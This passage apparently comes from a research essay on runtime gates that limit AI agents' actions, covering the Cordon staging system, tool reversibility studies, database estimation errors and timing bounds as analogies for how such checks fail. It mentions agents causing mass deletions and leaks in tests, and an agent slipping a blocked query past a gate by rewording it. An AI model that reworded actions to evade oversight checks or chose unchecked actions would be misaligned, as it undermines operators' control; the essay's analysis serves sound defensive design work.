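1. **Prepare.** Changes to files go to a "shadow" copy, which the agent sees as if the changes were real. Messages and other outside effects wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which results each step used, so it can trace the message back through the summary to the logs.
2. **Validate.** When the task is ready to commit, Cordon checks all the file changes, waiting effects and permissions together against the operator's policy.
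3. **Commit or abort.** If the check succeeds, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the approved messages. Otherwise it discards both.

Cordon thus applies its thresholds to effects that have already occurred in the shadow copy. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command in a folder where it was allowed to delete files. The command deleted far more files than the policy allowed, so Cordon aborted the transaction and the real files survived. In another, a routine-looking helper command secretly added a line to a configuration file for SSH, a program for remote logins. Cordon found the altered file, while a gate that judges commands by their text would have had to recognize the danger in advance. At least for files, checking effects removes the blind spot that makes forecasts so unreliable for scripts.

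Chen, Dong and colleagues built 45 risky tasks that combine nine kinds of existing defense with five kinds of harm, including mass deletions and leaks of secrets. An agent without protection did the harm in all 45. Imitations of the existing defenses stopped the harm in 14 tasks, noticed it only afterwards in five and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it in all 45. This is a strong result, but the team built the tasks around the failures that Cordon is meant to catch. Even in a random sample of 45 tasks, finding no misses would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 6.4%.

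On risky tasks, Cordon raised the mean time per task from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when reviewers approved every flagged transaction. The mean fell to 23.6 seconds when they rejected risky ones, because rejection ended some runs early. Leaving out the time spent waiting for approval, Cordon's processing took 22–23% of the total on these tasks. On parts of two benchmarks with harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it, scoring 90.0% against 87.5% on one and 100% in both cases on the other.

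In 15 trials based on five failed runs, rolling back the agent's file changes left no unwanted differences, and the agent could resume its work every time. The rollback itself took a median of 4 milliseconds. The restore and reset commands of Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 unwanted differences, largely because they ignore files that Git doesn't track. Even when those files were also deleted, three trials failed because Git had not restored changed file permissions.

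The guarantees cover only what passes through Cordon. If a plugin changes something that Cordon can't observe, Cordon can't roll the change back. It either refuses such calls or records them for later review.

### What no rollback can reach

Discarding a shadow copy doesn't recall a message that the agent has already sent. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) notes that emails and payments remain sent even if the agent's transaction aborts. The owner of a leaked password can change it but can't undo the leak.

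*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) estimates how common such actions are. It sorts 536 tools by how well someone could recover from a successful call. The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to software.

| Class | What recovery requires | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | 333 |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | 31 |
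| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 |
| Irreversible | Impossible | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are labeled irreversible and only 15% fully restorable. The labels are AI-assisted drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help, 75 stayed the same, 67 moved to a more severe class and six to a milder one. The counts also don't show how often agents use each tool. But they suggest rollback alone couldn't fully undo a large share of the actions an agent could take.

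Researchers also disagree about what counts as undoing an action. Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example. Waghmare and Sufi treat a message intended for outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete it, because people may have read it. Their view seems right for a gate meant to prevent leaks.

Restoring an earlier state can even cause new harm. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let another writer change it, and then restored the saved version. This erased the other writer's work in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions kept the later work when it was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. The longer a system waits to undo an action, the more often this problem is likely to arise.

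Stopping an outside action halfway is also risky because the agent may not know whether it took effect. Ethereum undoes a program's changes when the program runs out of gas, but when a call to a payment service times out, the payment may have gone through anyway, and an agent that tries again may pay twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tests agents with a rule to check whether the first attempt took effect before repeating it. Services can also accept a unique key with each request to recognize repeats, but only one of the four social networks in that test honors such keys. *UndoBench* (2026) likewise reports severe duplicate effects when confirmations get lost.

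A runtime limit can act only on harm that somebody is already measuring, and some harm also appears too late. If the services that needed the old version of Python hadn't failed by the end of the task, the agent that replaced the operating system's version would have passed a check at that point.

### Holding back what can't be undone

Supporters can reply that the system should delay irreversible actions. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes putting reversible changes through a buffer that can roll them back, and using a separate procedure for emails, public posts and blockchain transactions. Cordon's outbox keeps messages reversible until they are released. If an agent writes 500 emails during a task, the gate can count them and check their contents and recipients before any are sent.

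Delay doesn't suit every task. An agent that books a trip may have to pay for the flight before it chooses a hotel, because the arrival time isn't confirmed until it pays. The operator then has to split the task into several transactions, and can't roll back the whole task after the first one commits.

Under this arrangement, the system still has to predict which actions need to wait. This is easier than predicting how much harm they will do, because an email is irreversible whether it goes to one person or a thousand. POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed call and rejects the call if it scores too low for reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi use fixed rules and treat unknown tools as irreversible, so a gap in the rules leads to a false block rather than a miss.

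The classification can still be wrong. Visiting a web page looks like harmless reading, but the request can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A simple rule requiring approval for every change would have flagged 18 of these actions. Their own rules flagged all 29, including the 11 that the simple rule would have missed, which were all web visits that could have leaked data the agent had already read.

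The main burden is the number of approvals. In 1,209 harmless runs, the rules would have required approval 1,904 times. The agent had originally succeeded in 770 of those runs, and about 85% of these (all but 119) would have needed a person to intervene. Saving a copy of files before changing them removed only one of the 1,904 requests. An operator who wants fewer interruptions has to let some irreversible actions run without approval, which again requires estimating how much harm each one would do. Staging makes this estimate easier because the gate can read the finished message and its list of recipients, though it can't see what the recipients will do with the message.

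## How large the errors get, and whether they grow with each step

An operator who lets some irreversible actions run without approval relies on the gate's estimates, especially for the most harmful actions. Databases are a good place to test how accurate estimates made in advance can be, because an optimizer estimates row counts before a query runs and researchers can count the rows afterwards. The typical estimate for a simple step is almost perfect, but some estimates are wrong by factors of thousands, and the errors usually grow as a query combines more tables.

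### Multiplying as if conditions were independent

An optimizer can't store the answer to every possible query, so it works from summaries. For each column, PostgreSQL keeps the most common values with their frequencies, a histogram, and an estimate of the number of different values. It uses these to estimate each condition's selectivity, the share of rows that meet it. If a query has several conditions, PostgreSQL multiplies their selectivities, which is correct only if the conditions are independent.

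In the earlier example of Honda Accords, 10% of the cars are Hondas and 1% are Accords. For a table of 1,000,000 cars, the optimizer estimates that there are 1,000 Honda Accords, when there are actually 10,000. If the query also includes a condition that the manufacturer is Japanese, which is true of 30% of the cars, the estimate falls to 300 while the true number is still 10,000. Conditions that exclude each other make the estimate too high instead. If 10% of the cars are Toyotas, the optimizer estimates that there are 1,000 Toyota Accords, when there are none.

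Joins pass the error on. Suppose a second table lists 2,000,000 repairs to these cars. For repairs to Honda Accords, the traditional join formula gives

1,000 × 2,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 2,000 repairs.

If Accords need an average number of repairs, the true figure is 20,000 records and the error is still a factor of 10. If they need three times the average, the true figure is 60,000 and the error has grown to a factor of 30. A gate that used this estimate to block deletions of more than 5,000 records would let an agent delete all 60,000.

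Correlations between tables are especially hard for optimizers to handle. Leis and colleagues give the example of actors born in Paris, who are likely to play in French movies. None of the five systems they tested could detect such a pattern.

Sampling helps with estimates for a single table. The database HyPer takes a random sample of 1,000 rows per table and checks each row against all the conditions at once. A sample of the cars would contain about ten Honda Accords, so the estimate would be roughly right. But if only 1 row in 100,000 meets the conditions, the sample contains no such row 99% of the time, and HyPer falls back on a rule of thumb. Most of its single-table errors above a factor of 2 were for conditions about this rare. A gate that learns from a sample of past actions has the same problem with any type of action too rare to appear in the sample.

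### How errors multiply across joins

Ioannidis and Christodoulakis (1991), in *On the Propagation of Errors in the Size of Join Results*, turned the folklore that errors grow exponentially into a theorem. They considered queries that join several tables on one shared column, such as a customer number. For each customer, the error in the result is the product of the errors in the tables:

true rows / estimated rows = r₀ × r₁ × … × r_N.

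Here N is the number of joins, which combine N + 1 tables. Each r is the customer's true row count in one table divided by the estimated count.

Suppose there are only two customers, one with 15 rows in every table and the other with 5. The optimizer stores only the average, 10, so it underestimates the first customer's row count by a factor of 1.5 and overestimates the second's by a factor of 2. For a query that joins two tables, it estimates 10 × 10 rows per customer, or 200 in total. The true size is 15 × 15 + 5 × 5 = 250.

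| Tables joined | Estimated rows | True rows | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 3,500 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 51,250 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 20 billion | 577 billion | 29 |

The average stored for each table is exact, yet the error grows because the larger customer accounts for a growing share of the result. If the customer with 15 rows in one table were equally likely to have 5 in the next, the overestimates and underestimates would cancel on average. In real data, though, the same values tend to be common in most tables. Ioannidis and Christodoulakis therefore argue that limiting the average error does not limit the error on any specific query, and that a database should limit the maximum error instead.

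By their formulas, if the estimate for every customer is to be too low by at most a factor of 10, the estimates for the individual tables can be too low by at most a factor of 10^(1/(N+1)), where N is the number of joins. This is 1.78 for three joins and only 1.23 for ten. If the table estimates can be too low by a factor of 2, the limit of 10 holds for at most two joins, because a third could bring the error to 16. Forecasts over several steps of an agent's work could get worse in the same way if each prediction builds on the last.

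The theorem assumes that all joins match equal values, that each table is joined on only one column, and that every table contains the same set of values. Errors don't always keep growing with each join. In one of the paper's examples, each table has 10,000 rows and 100 different values, some slightly more common than others. Storing the exact count for only the most common value in every table greatly reduced the error. Beyond a certain number of joins, the error fell, because the value with the exact count made up a growing share of the result. But correcting the counts for only one table didn't help as long as the optimizer used plain averages for the others.

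This seems useful for gates. The owner of a customer database could keep exact figures for the largest customers, who matter most when an estimate is badly wrong, but only if the owner knows in advance where the large numbers are.

### Five databases and the same film data

The best-known test of these estimates is the Join Order Benchmark, which Leis and colleagues introduced in 2015. It has 113 queries, each with 3 to 16 joins, on the Internet Movie Database, a collection of 21 tables about films, actors and production companies. The researchers wrote the queries to resemble questions a film enthusiast might ask and didn't try to trick the optimizers.

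They loaded the data into PostgreSQL, HyPer and three commercial systems, labeled A, B and C. For every intermediate result of every query, they recorded each system's estimate and counted the actual rows. These are the q-errors for the 629 selections from single tables.

| System | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 1.00 | 2.08 | 6.10 | 207 |
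| A | 1.01 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 43.4 |
| B | 1.00 | 6.03 | 30.2 | 104,000 |
| C | 1.06 | 1,677 | 5,367 | 20,471 |
| HyPer | 1.02 | 4.47 | 8.00 | 2,084 |

All five medians are almost perfect, but the largest errors differ by a factor of about 2,400. System B ties with PostgreSQL for the best median but has by far the worst maximum error. System C is wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 in at least a tenth of cases, despite its almost perfect median.

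Joins made the estimates much worse. PostgreSQL was wrong by a factor of 10 or more in 16% of cases with one join, 32% with two and 52% with three. For system A, the best of the five, the figures were 15%, 25% and 36%. All the systems were routinely wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, and the worst underestimates were off by a factor of about 100 million.

In the bell-curve model of errors, PostgreSQL's percentages correspond to a spread s of about 0.7 after one join, 1.0 after two and 1.55 after three. To miss only 1 in 10,000 harmful actions, a gate with such errors would need a safety margin of about 440 after one join, 5,500 after two and 600,000 after three. These figures are rough and probably too low, because the model leaves out PostgreSQL's tendency to underestimate. Even so, a margin that is adequate for one step can be far too small two steps later.

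The underestimates come mainly from assuming that a query's conditions are independent. As a query joins more tables, it applies more conditions, so its results tend to shrink, but by less than they would if the conditions were independent. System B often estimated that queries with more than two joins would return a single row.

PostgreSQL also gave different estimates for the same query depending on how it was written. Swapping the order of tables or conditions in the text of a query with two joins produced estimates of 3, 9, 128 and 310 rows, when the true number was 2,600. One cause was that PostgreSQL rounds any estimate below one row up to one, so the result depends on the order of the calculation. A gate with a threshold of 100 rows would block two of these versions and allow the other two, although all four do the same thing. If the gate allows retries, an agent could therefore get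 a blocked query through by rewording it.

Better data didn't reliably help either. PostgreSQL estimates the number of distinct values in a column from a sample, and for large tables its counts were far too low. When Leis and colleagues replaced them with the true counts, the spread of the errors in the join estimates shrank slightly, but the joins were underestimated even more. The low counts had raised the join estimates, which happened to bring them closer to the truth.

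The size of the errors also depends on the test data. PostgreSQL's estimates were much better on TPC-H, a standard benchmark with artificial data. The program that generates this data spreads values evenly and independently, which is what the optimizers assume. A developer who tests a gate on simulated actions could get similarly misleading results if the simulation and the estimator share simplifications.

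### What the errors cost, and how to avoid most of the cost

A wrong row count matters only if it makes the optimizer choose a slow plan. To measure this, Leis and colleagues fed each system's estimates into PostgreSQL, ran the resulting plans and compared their running times with those of the plans PostgreSQL chose when it had the true row counts. The table shows the share of queries in each group.

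| Source of estimates | Under 1.1 times as long | 1.1–2 times | 2–10 times | 10–100 times | Over 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 40% | 25% | 25% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| A | 57% | 21% | 14% | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| B | 36% | 18% | 15% | 7.1% | 25% |
| C | 40% | 35% | 13% | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| HyPer | 40% | 27% | 19% | 8.0% | 6.2% |

When PostgreSQL used its own estimates, about 65% of the queries took less than twice as long as they should have, but about one in ten took more than ten times as long. According to *Still Asking*, a 2025 retrospective by Leis and colleagues, roughly 10% of the queries didn't finish in a reasonable time. System A had the most accurate estimates and the most queries with no real slowdown, but it also had more extreme slowdowns than PostgreSQL.

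Most of the queries that never finished ran too long because PostgreSQL had chosen a nested-loop join, which compares every row of one table with every row of another. The usual alternative, a hash join, puts one table's rows into a lookup structure and goes through the other table once. If the optimizer expects one row on one side of the join and a million on the other, both methods should take about a million steps. The nested loop can then save almost no time, but PostgreSQL still chooses it if it looks even slightly faster. If there are really 10,000 rows instead of one, the hash join still takes about a million steps, while the nested loop takes 10 billion.

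The researchers therefore turned off nested-loop joins, except those that use an index to find matching rows. Every query then finished, and none ran slower than before.

Many of the remaining slow queries involved hash joins for which PostgreSQL had made the lookup structure too small, again because of an underestimate. The next version of PostgreSQL would measure the actual number of rows and enlarge the structure while the query ran. With this change added, less than 4% of the queries took more than twice as long as with the true row counts, even though the estimates were no more accurate.

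I consider this the most instructive result in the database record for anyone who designs a gate.

It removed most of the damage without improving any predictions, partly by taking away an option that was rarely worth the risk and partly by replacing a forecast with a measurement at run time. An AI agent's equivalent might be a delete command that moves files to a recoverable folder, so that an underestimate uses up some disk space instead of destroying the files.

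The remedy worked less well when the optimizer had more plans to choose from. The database had indexes only on primary keys, the columns that identify each row. When the researchers also indexed the columns that refer to other tables, about 40% of the queries took at least twice as long as with the true row counts. Overall performance generally improved because the best plans were much faster, but good plans became rarer. The share of plans within a factor of 1.5 of the best one fell from 39% to 4%, and the average gap between the best and worst plan rose from a factor of 115 to about 48,000. By analogy, the same estimation errors would probably do more damage in an agent with a general-purpose shell than in one with a few narrow tools.

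### Errors in production

The Join Order Benchmark has only 113 queries, and its creators don't claim that the queries represent real workloads. Cloud providers have since published figures on the queries their customers run.

Amazon's Redshift data warehouse predicts how long each query will take, and sends short and long queries to separate queues. *Stage* (Wu, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) describes a predictor with three parts. For the approximately 60% of queries that the same customer has run recently, it uses the earlier running times. Otherwise, a small model trained on that customer's queries predicts the running time and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. If the predicted time is long and the uncertainty is high, a larger neural network trained on many customers' queries makes the prediction instead.

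Wu and colleagues tested the predictor on 27.4 million queries from 300 of Redshift's highest-paying installations. The median q-error was 1.60, the 90th percentile was 19 and the mean was 55. The predictor it was meant to replace had a median of 4.08 and a mean of 172. The errors are more worrying for a gate when the queries are grouped by how long they actually ran.

| Running time | Queries | Median q-error | 90th percentile | Mean |
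|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | 22,015,851 | 1.92 | 26.25 | 44 |
| 10–60 seconds | 5,085,965 | 1.18 | 2.16 | 72 |
| 1–2 minutes | 163,913 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 252 |
| 2–5 minutes | 83,590 | 1.59 | 5.83 | 307 |
| Over 5 minutes | 92,041 | 1.48 | 6.12 | 1,084 |

For the longest queries, the median and 90th percentile errors are smaller than for the shortest, but the mean error is about 25 times as large. Since 90% of these predictions were within a factor of 6.12, the other 10% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 10,000 on average. These were almost certainly underestimates, which are the worse kind of error for a gate. An overestimate of that size would mean predicting that a five-minute query takes more than a month.

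One reason is that only about 1% of the queries ran for more than a minute, so the models had few long ones to learn from. The team tried to counter this by reserving part of the training data for long queries. A developer who trains a gate on an agent's past actions should expect the same shortage, since disasters are even rarer than long queries.

A more accurate prediction can still lead to a worse decision. Wu and colleagues describe a query that takes 30 seconds and belongs in the queue for long queries. The new predictor might predict 5 seconds, which is off by a factor of 6, and send the query to the short queue, where it holds up the others. The old one might predict 900 seconds, which is off by a factor of 30, but still send it to the right queue because 900 seconds is also above the cutoff. This may be one reason why the new predictor, which cut average waiting and running time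 by 20% overall in simulations, made things worse on somewhat less than a tenth of the installations.

In the Redshift study, the small model's uncertainty estimates were a good guide to its actual errors. The median installation scored 0.9 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of queries by error. A gate with such a signal could refer its least certain predictions to a person. But the scores were low mainly on installations with few past queries to learn from, and a gate would have similarly little to learn from when an agent tries something new.

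Microsoft's Fabric data warehouse allocates processor capacity to each stage of a query according to the estimated number and size of its rows. *The Case for Cardinality Lower Bounds*, by Stoian and colleagues, reports production results from all of Microsoft's cloud regions in February 2026. More than 99% of stages got at least as much capacity as they needed. But 1 in 10,000 got less than a seventieth of what it needed, and the most extreme cases got less than a thousandth. 0.05% of extreme underestimates caused 95% of the total shortfall, and thousands of queries a day ran slowly as a result.

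A wrong prediction in a data warehouse only causes a delay, and the operator can rerun a failed query. If an agent deletes records or leaks passwords, the harm may be permanent.

### Why learned estimators haven't solved the problem

Machine learning seems well suited to this problem because databases can supply many examples with known answers. Some learned estimators learn from past queries and their results, while others model the data itself. According to Leis and colleagues, several independent studies confirm that these methods can achieve lower q-errors than traditional ones on standard benchmarks.

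Learned corrections can also reduce the largest errors. *TiCard* (2025) adds one to the estimates of TiDB, a distributed database. TiDB's own estimates had a median q-error of 1.003 on the test set, but a mean of 3,046 and a 99th percentile of about 38,000. One version of the correction lowered the mean to 132 and the 99th percentile to about 3,400, and the share of errors above a factor of 100 fell from 12.5% to 4–5%. Even with that correction, 1 estimate in 100 was still wrong by a factor of more than 3,000.

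Despite such results, companies have not widely adopted learned estimators. Leis and colleagues say the estimators take a lot of computation to train and run, adapt poorly when the data changes, lack good training data, and are hard to predict because nobody can inspect how they reach their estimates. Some are too slow to be practical. Wu and colleagues mention a predictor that needs 100 milliseconds per query, longer than 40% of Redshift's queries take to run.

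Regressions are another obstacle. Users quickly complain when a query gets slower but rarely notice when one gets faster, so a method that improves the average can still be unacceptable if it makes a few queries much slower. Operators of gates should probably be at least as strict. A new estimator that halves the typical error isn't an improvement if it underestimates one kind of mass deletion that the old one caught.

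Learned estimators can also be weakest on the largest results. *LEARNT* (2026) tested several on searches for a pattern of text, such as all names that contain "son". For some, the error tended to increase with the true number of matches, probably because most training examples had few matches. In the same tests, PostgreSQL had a low error on searches with 11 to 20 matches, but only by accident, because it usually predicted 11 whatever the search.

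A model that predicts well can still make poor decisions. In *JOB-COMPLEX*, Wehrstein, Eckmann and colleagues (2025) made 30 of the film queries harder, for example by joining tables on text columns. They then had nine learned models predict the running times of many possible plans for each query and choose the fastest. One model, ZeroShot, had a median q-error of 1.58 on the original benchmark and 1.60 on the harder one. But its chosen plans took 2.4 times as long in total as the best available ones on the original queries, and 9.7 times as long on the harder ones. For the best learned models, the ratio on the harder queries was about 8, compared with 11 for PostgreSQL.

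An older IBM project, the Learning Optimizer, recorded the true row counts of database queries as they ran and used them to correct later estimates. The original estimates had usually been too low, so the corrections made plans that had already run seem to need more work. Plans that had never run kept their underestimates, so they looked better than they were. Database researchers call this "fleeing from knowledge to ignorance", and Leis and colleagues suspect that it also affects many newer methods. It is a form of the optimizer's curse. If a developer corrects a gate's estimate for each type of action that has caused trouble, an agent that looks for actions with low predicted harm will increasingly choose types that nobody has checked.

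### Overestimates and harmless errors

Not all evidence suggests that underestimates grow. *SQLStorm* (Schmidt, Leis and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to write queries on data from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and its sister sites. More than 18,000 of the queries ran on at least one of three databases. They use far more of the database language than the film queries do, and may be closer to what an AI agent would write.

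On this benchmark, overestimates were more common than underestimates. Schmidt and colleagues attribute this to joins combined with other operations, such as grouping and totaling rows, and to joins with incorrect conditions. On other queries, over Stack Overflow data, Stoian and colleagues found that PostgreSQL, Fabric and a third database, DuckDB, overwhelmingly underestimated the results. The direction of the errors evidently depends on the queries, so a developer can't assume that errors will mostly be on the safe side, or that their direction will stay the same when the agent's tasks change.

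The errors still grew with the number of steps in at least two of the three systems. The median error was a factor close to 1 for results that depended on up to three earlier operations. With eight or more, PostgreSQL and DuckDB were wrong by a factor of at least 100 for most queries. In Umbra, a research database, the median error stayed below a factor of 3 at every depth, so a good design can keep the typical error from growing. But a significant share of Umbra's estimates were still wrong by a factor of more than 10,000.

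The better argument for optimism is that many large errors do no damage. Leis and colleagues explain that the misjudged step may be a small part of the query, or the optimizer may misjudge the alternatives by a similar factor, so that the best plan still looks best. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru likewise found that the size of a query's errors is a poor guide to how bad its plan will be. They confirmed this with actual running times in PostgreSQL, where error size had a correlation of −0.16 with the slowdown, and their measure of how bad a query's alternative plans are had a correlation of 0.42.

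The first reason partly applies to gates. If a gate predicts that an agent will delete 3 records and the agent deletes 30, the error doesn't change the decision when the threshold is 1,000. The second reason doesn't apply, because an optimizer compares estimates with each other, while a gate compares one estimate with a fixed number. If all of an optimizer's estimates are a hundredth of the true values, it still chooses the best plan. A gate with the same error allows actions that do up to a hundred times as much harm as its threshold permits.

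## Whether proven bounds stay tight enough to use

A sound upper bound rules out the large underestimates found in query optimizers, but a bound far above the true value would block many harmless actions. Timing analysis has produced tight bounds, within about 30% of measured times, for carefully written programs on simple processors. Tight bounds are harder to get for newer processors and less orderly programs.

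### Programs that share a processor

Each core of a multicore processor can run its own program. The cores usually share the main memory and part of the cache, so a program may have to wait while another core uses them. How long it waits depends on what the other cores are doing, which can't be determined from the program's own code.

Wegener (2017), in *Towards Multicore WCET Analysis*, reports that the slowest memory write on one eight-core chip took 39 cycles with one core active and 1,007 with all eight. Ignoring the delays from other active cores can make a bound on execution time too low, while assuming the longest delay at every access can make it far too high. Wegener works for AbsInt, which sells the static analysis tool aiT, but doesn't claim that static analysis has solved this problem.

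Hostile programs can cause even longer delays. Bechtel and Yun (2019), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, slowed a task on another core more than 300-fold, even when they divided the shared cache between the cores. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) describes an attack that floods a single section of the cache and slows a task up to 10-fold, even if the task has its own core and cache space.

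*Parallelism-Aware Memory Interference Delay Analysis for COTS Multicore Systems* (2014) calculates a bound for a four-core Intel processor. In the worst case, a read from main memory has to wait for 30 reads by the other three cores, at 4 memory cycles each, and for 4 writes, at 27 cycles each. Switching from writing to reading takes another 4 cycles. The longest wait is therefore

30 × 4 + 4 × 27 + 4 = 232 memory cycles,

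or about 434 nanoseconds. One test program, libquantum, needs main memory about 32,500 times per millisecond when it runs alone. If every access had the longest wait, a millisecond of work would take

1 + 32,500 × 0.000434 ≈ 15.1 milliseconds.

It took 3.22 milliseconds with programs that use a lot of memory running on the other cores, so the bound was 4.7 times the measured time. One reason for the gap is that the processor can do other work while it waits. The test may also have missed the true worst case, so the bound may be tighter than it looks.

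Across all 19 test programs, the median bound was 57% above the measured time. But for two programs the bound was too low, by 5% and 26%. These programs hardly use main memory, so the analysis predicted almost no delay. The likely cause of the error was a shared table the processor uses to track unfinished cache requests. It has room for 32 reads, and the other three cores could take up 30 of these places. The analysis didn't include this table, so its bound was wrong even though the arithmetic was correct. An older analysis, which assumed that each of the other cores has only one request waiting at a time, gave bounds that were too low for 11 of the 19 programs.

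Better analysis tightens the bounds modestly. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cut the estimated cache interference between cores by 52% on average, but this lowered the bounds on worst-case execution time by only 9%.

Rapita Systems mentions static bounds more than 200 times as high as measured times on some multicore processors, but it gives no source for the figure and sells a rival method based on measurement. The academic results support a factor of up to about 5 on one processor, and they include some bounds that were too low.

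### What aviation regulators accept

If regulators insisted on a proven bound for every program, aircraft makers could hardly use multicore processors. Wegener notes that the public documentation for the eight-core chip doesn't describe the connection between its cores well enough for static analysis. VanderLeest and Thompson (2020) write in *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* that the effect of multiple cores on worst-case times is almost impossible to model. They work for Rapita, but they largely agree with Wegener on this point.

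The first widely used guidance was CAST's *Multi-core Processors* (2016), also known as CAST-32A. It was a position paper by a group of certification authorities and explicitly not official policy. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) turned much of it into official guidance for Europe. The American regulator followed in January 2024, according to Rapita Systems' *What is CAST-32A?*.

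Both documents ask developers of critical systems to identify how programs on different cores can delay each other, reduce these delays, and verify that the remedy works. Developers can determine a program's worst-case time separately if they have shown that no program can exceed its share of time and resources, whatever the other cores do, or if they have dealt with the interference for that program in another way. Otherwise, they must determine the time by analysis and confirm it by tests on the real processor with all the software running. EASA also suggests a "safety net", independent of the processor, that detects failures and contains their effects.

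VanderLeest and Thompson advise against the requirement that a processor "shall have bounded interference", because proving it would mean testing every pattern of access to every resource, including undocumented ones, which isn't possible. They recommend limiting the claim to the kinds of interference that the developer's analysis found significant. This is practical, but a kind of interference nobody thought of could still exceed the bound.

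A runtime limit can make the proof easier. In *Monitoring and WCET Analysis in COTS Multi-core-SoC-based Mixed-Criticality Systems*, Nowotsch, Paulitsch and colleagues give each program a budget of memory accesses, count them with hardware counters, and suspend any program that uses up its budget. Suppose a task makes 1,000 accesses, and each collision with an access from another core delays it by up to 100 cycles. Without a budget for the other core, the bound has to include 100,000 cycles of delay. If the other core can make only 200 accesses, there can be at most 200 collisions and 20,000 cycles of delay. The bound on delay is five times tighter because the system enforces a limit on the other core's accesses that the analysis couldn't prove.

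### When a faster step makes the whole run slower

On some processors, a faster step can make the whole program slower, which engineers call a timing anomaly. On these processors, an analysis that can't tell whether a piece of data will be in the cache can't safely assume that the data won't be there.

*What is a Timing Anomaly?* (Cassez, Hansen and Olesen, 2012) explains a classic example with five instructions, A to E. B needs the result of A. B and C use the same arithmetic unit, and if both are ready, B goes first because it is older. D and E run one after the other on a third unit, and D can't start until C has finished.

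| Instruction | Finishes at cycle, if A's data is in the cache | Finishes at cycle, if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 7 |
| E | 12 | 11 |

If A is fast, B is ready early and delays C by one cycle, which also delays D and E. If A is slow, C doesn't have to wait for B, so the program finishes at cycle 11 instead of 12, even though A takes eight cycles longer. An analysis that covered only the slow case would give a bound of 11 cycles, which is too low.

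A safe analysis has to follow both cases, and 20 such uncertain accesses in a row give about a million combinations. Other anomalies involve predictions and caches. *A Definition and Classification of Timing Anomalies*, by Reineke, Wachter and colleagues, explains that finding one instruction quickly can give the processor time to fetch others it won't need, and these can push useful data out of the cache.

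In some cases, no fixed allowance is enough. *Timing Anomalies Reloaded* (Gebhard, 2010) describes a cache with two places that always discards the most recently used item. A program keeps reading items a and b in turn. If the cache starts empty, the first two reads are slow and all later ones are fast. If the cache starts with a and an unrelated item c, and a was used last, the first read is fast. After that, a and b keep replacing each other while c stays, so every later read is slow. The time gap between the two cases keeps growing until the program stops.

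Gebhard also found a timing anomaly in a fairly simple processor, and this anomaly could raise the bound by up to 20%. Even processors designed to be predictable have some of these problems. Rouizi, Asavoae and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Timing Anomalies in Predictable In-Order Pipelines* that in one such design, a faster step never makes the whole run slower. However, a small delay could still grow into a larger one, so adding up separate bounds for each component can be unsafe.

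Agents' scripts can have a similar problem. Suppose a script changes to a temporary folder and then deletes everything in the current folder. If the temporary folder doesn't exist, the first command fails, and the second deletes everything in the folder where the script started. An analysis that bounds the two commands separately and assumes the first succeeds would give a bound that is much too low.

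### The work needed for a tight bound

*Static WCET Analysis of Real-Time Task-Oriented Code in Vehicle Control Systems*, by Sehlberg, Ermedahl and colleagues, describes how much work went into Sehlberg's tight bounds for Volvo's construction vehicles. The conditions were favorable because the processor had one core and no cache, and the programs had few loops.

They first ran aiT on 24 tasks without adding any facts about the programs. Preparing the files took about two hours and the analysis about 70 minutes. The tool found no bound for seven of the tasks, mainly because it couldn't determine how many times some loops would repeat.

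For the 13 tasks that they compared with measured times, Sehlberg et al. also told the tool which paths were impossible, such as those that require a variable to be both 0 and 1. This lowered the bounds by 5% to 31%, leaving them 4% to 33% above the measured times. The work took about an hour for each of the smaller tasks, but about seven weeks for the two largest together. The largest task needed 11 annotations to get any bound and another 103 to lower that bound by 21%.

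Volvo had allowed 0.8 milliseconds for the largest task. The team measured 1.09 milliseconds on an emulator, and the proven bound was 1.45 milliseconds. The path they measured may be impossible in practice, but the static analysis had at least found a possible problem in the most complicated program.

Seven weeks of work can be worthwhile for software that will run in thousands of vehicles for years, but it isn't feasible for a script that an agent writes and runs once. A developer could spend that much effort on a tool that the agent uses every day. New scripts would need automatic analysis, and without help aiT failed on 29% of the Volvo tasks.

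### Extrapolating from measured times

Measurement-based probabilistic timing analysis is meant to avoid this work. Engineers run the program many times, divide the runs into blocks of, say, 50, and keep the longest time from each block. They then fit an extreme-value distribution, which describes the largest values in big samples, to these times and use it to calculate a time that the program should exceed only very rarely.

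In the simplest version, the chance that the longest run in a block exceeds x is

1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ) / β)),

where μ is the location of the distribution and β is its spread. If μ is 50 milliseconds and β is 1, the chance falls to 1 in a billion at 70.7 milliseconds. That would be an excellent result, since it is only 41% above the typical block maximum and requires no model of the processor.

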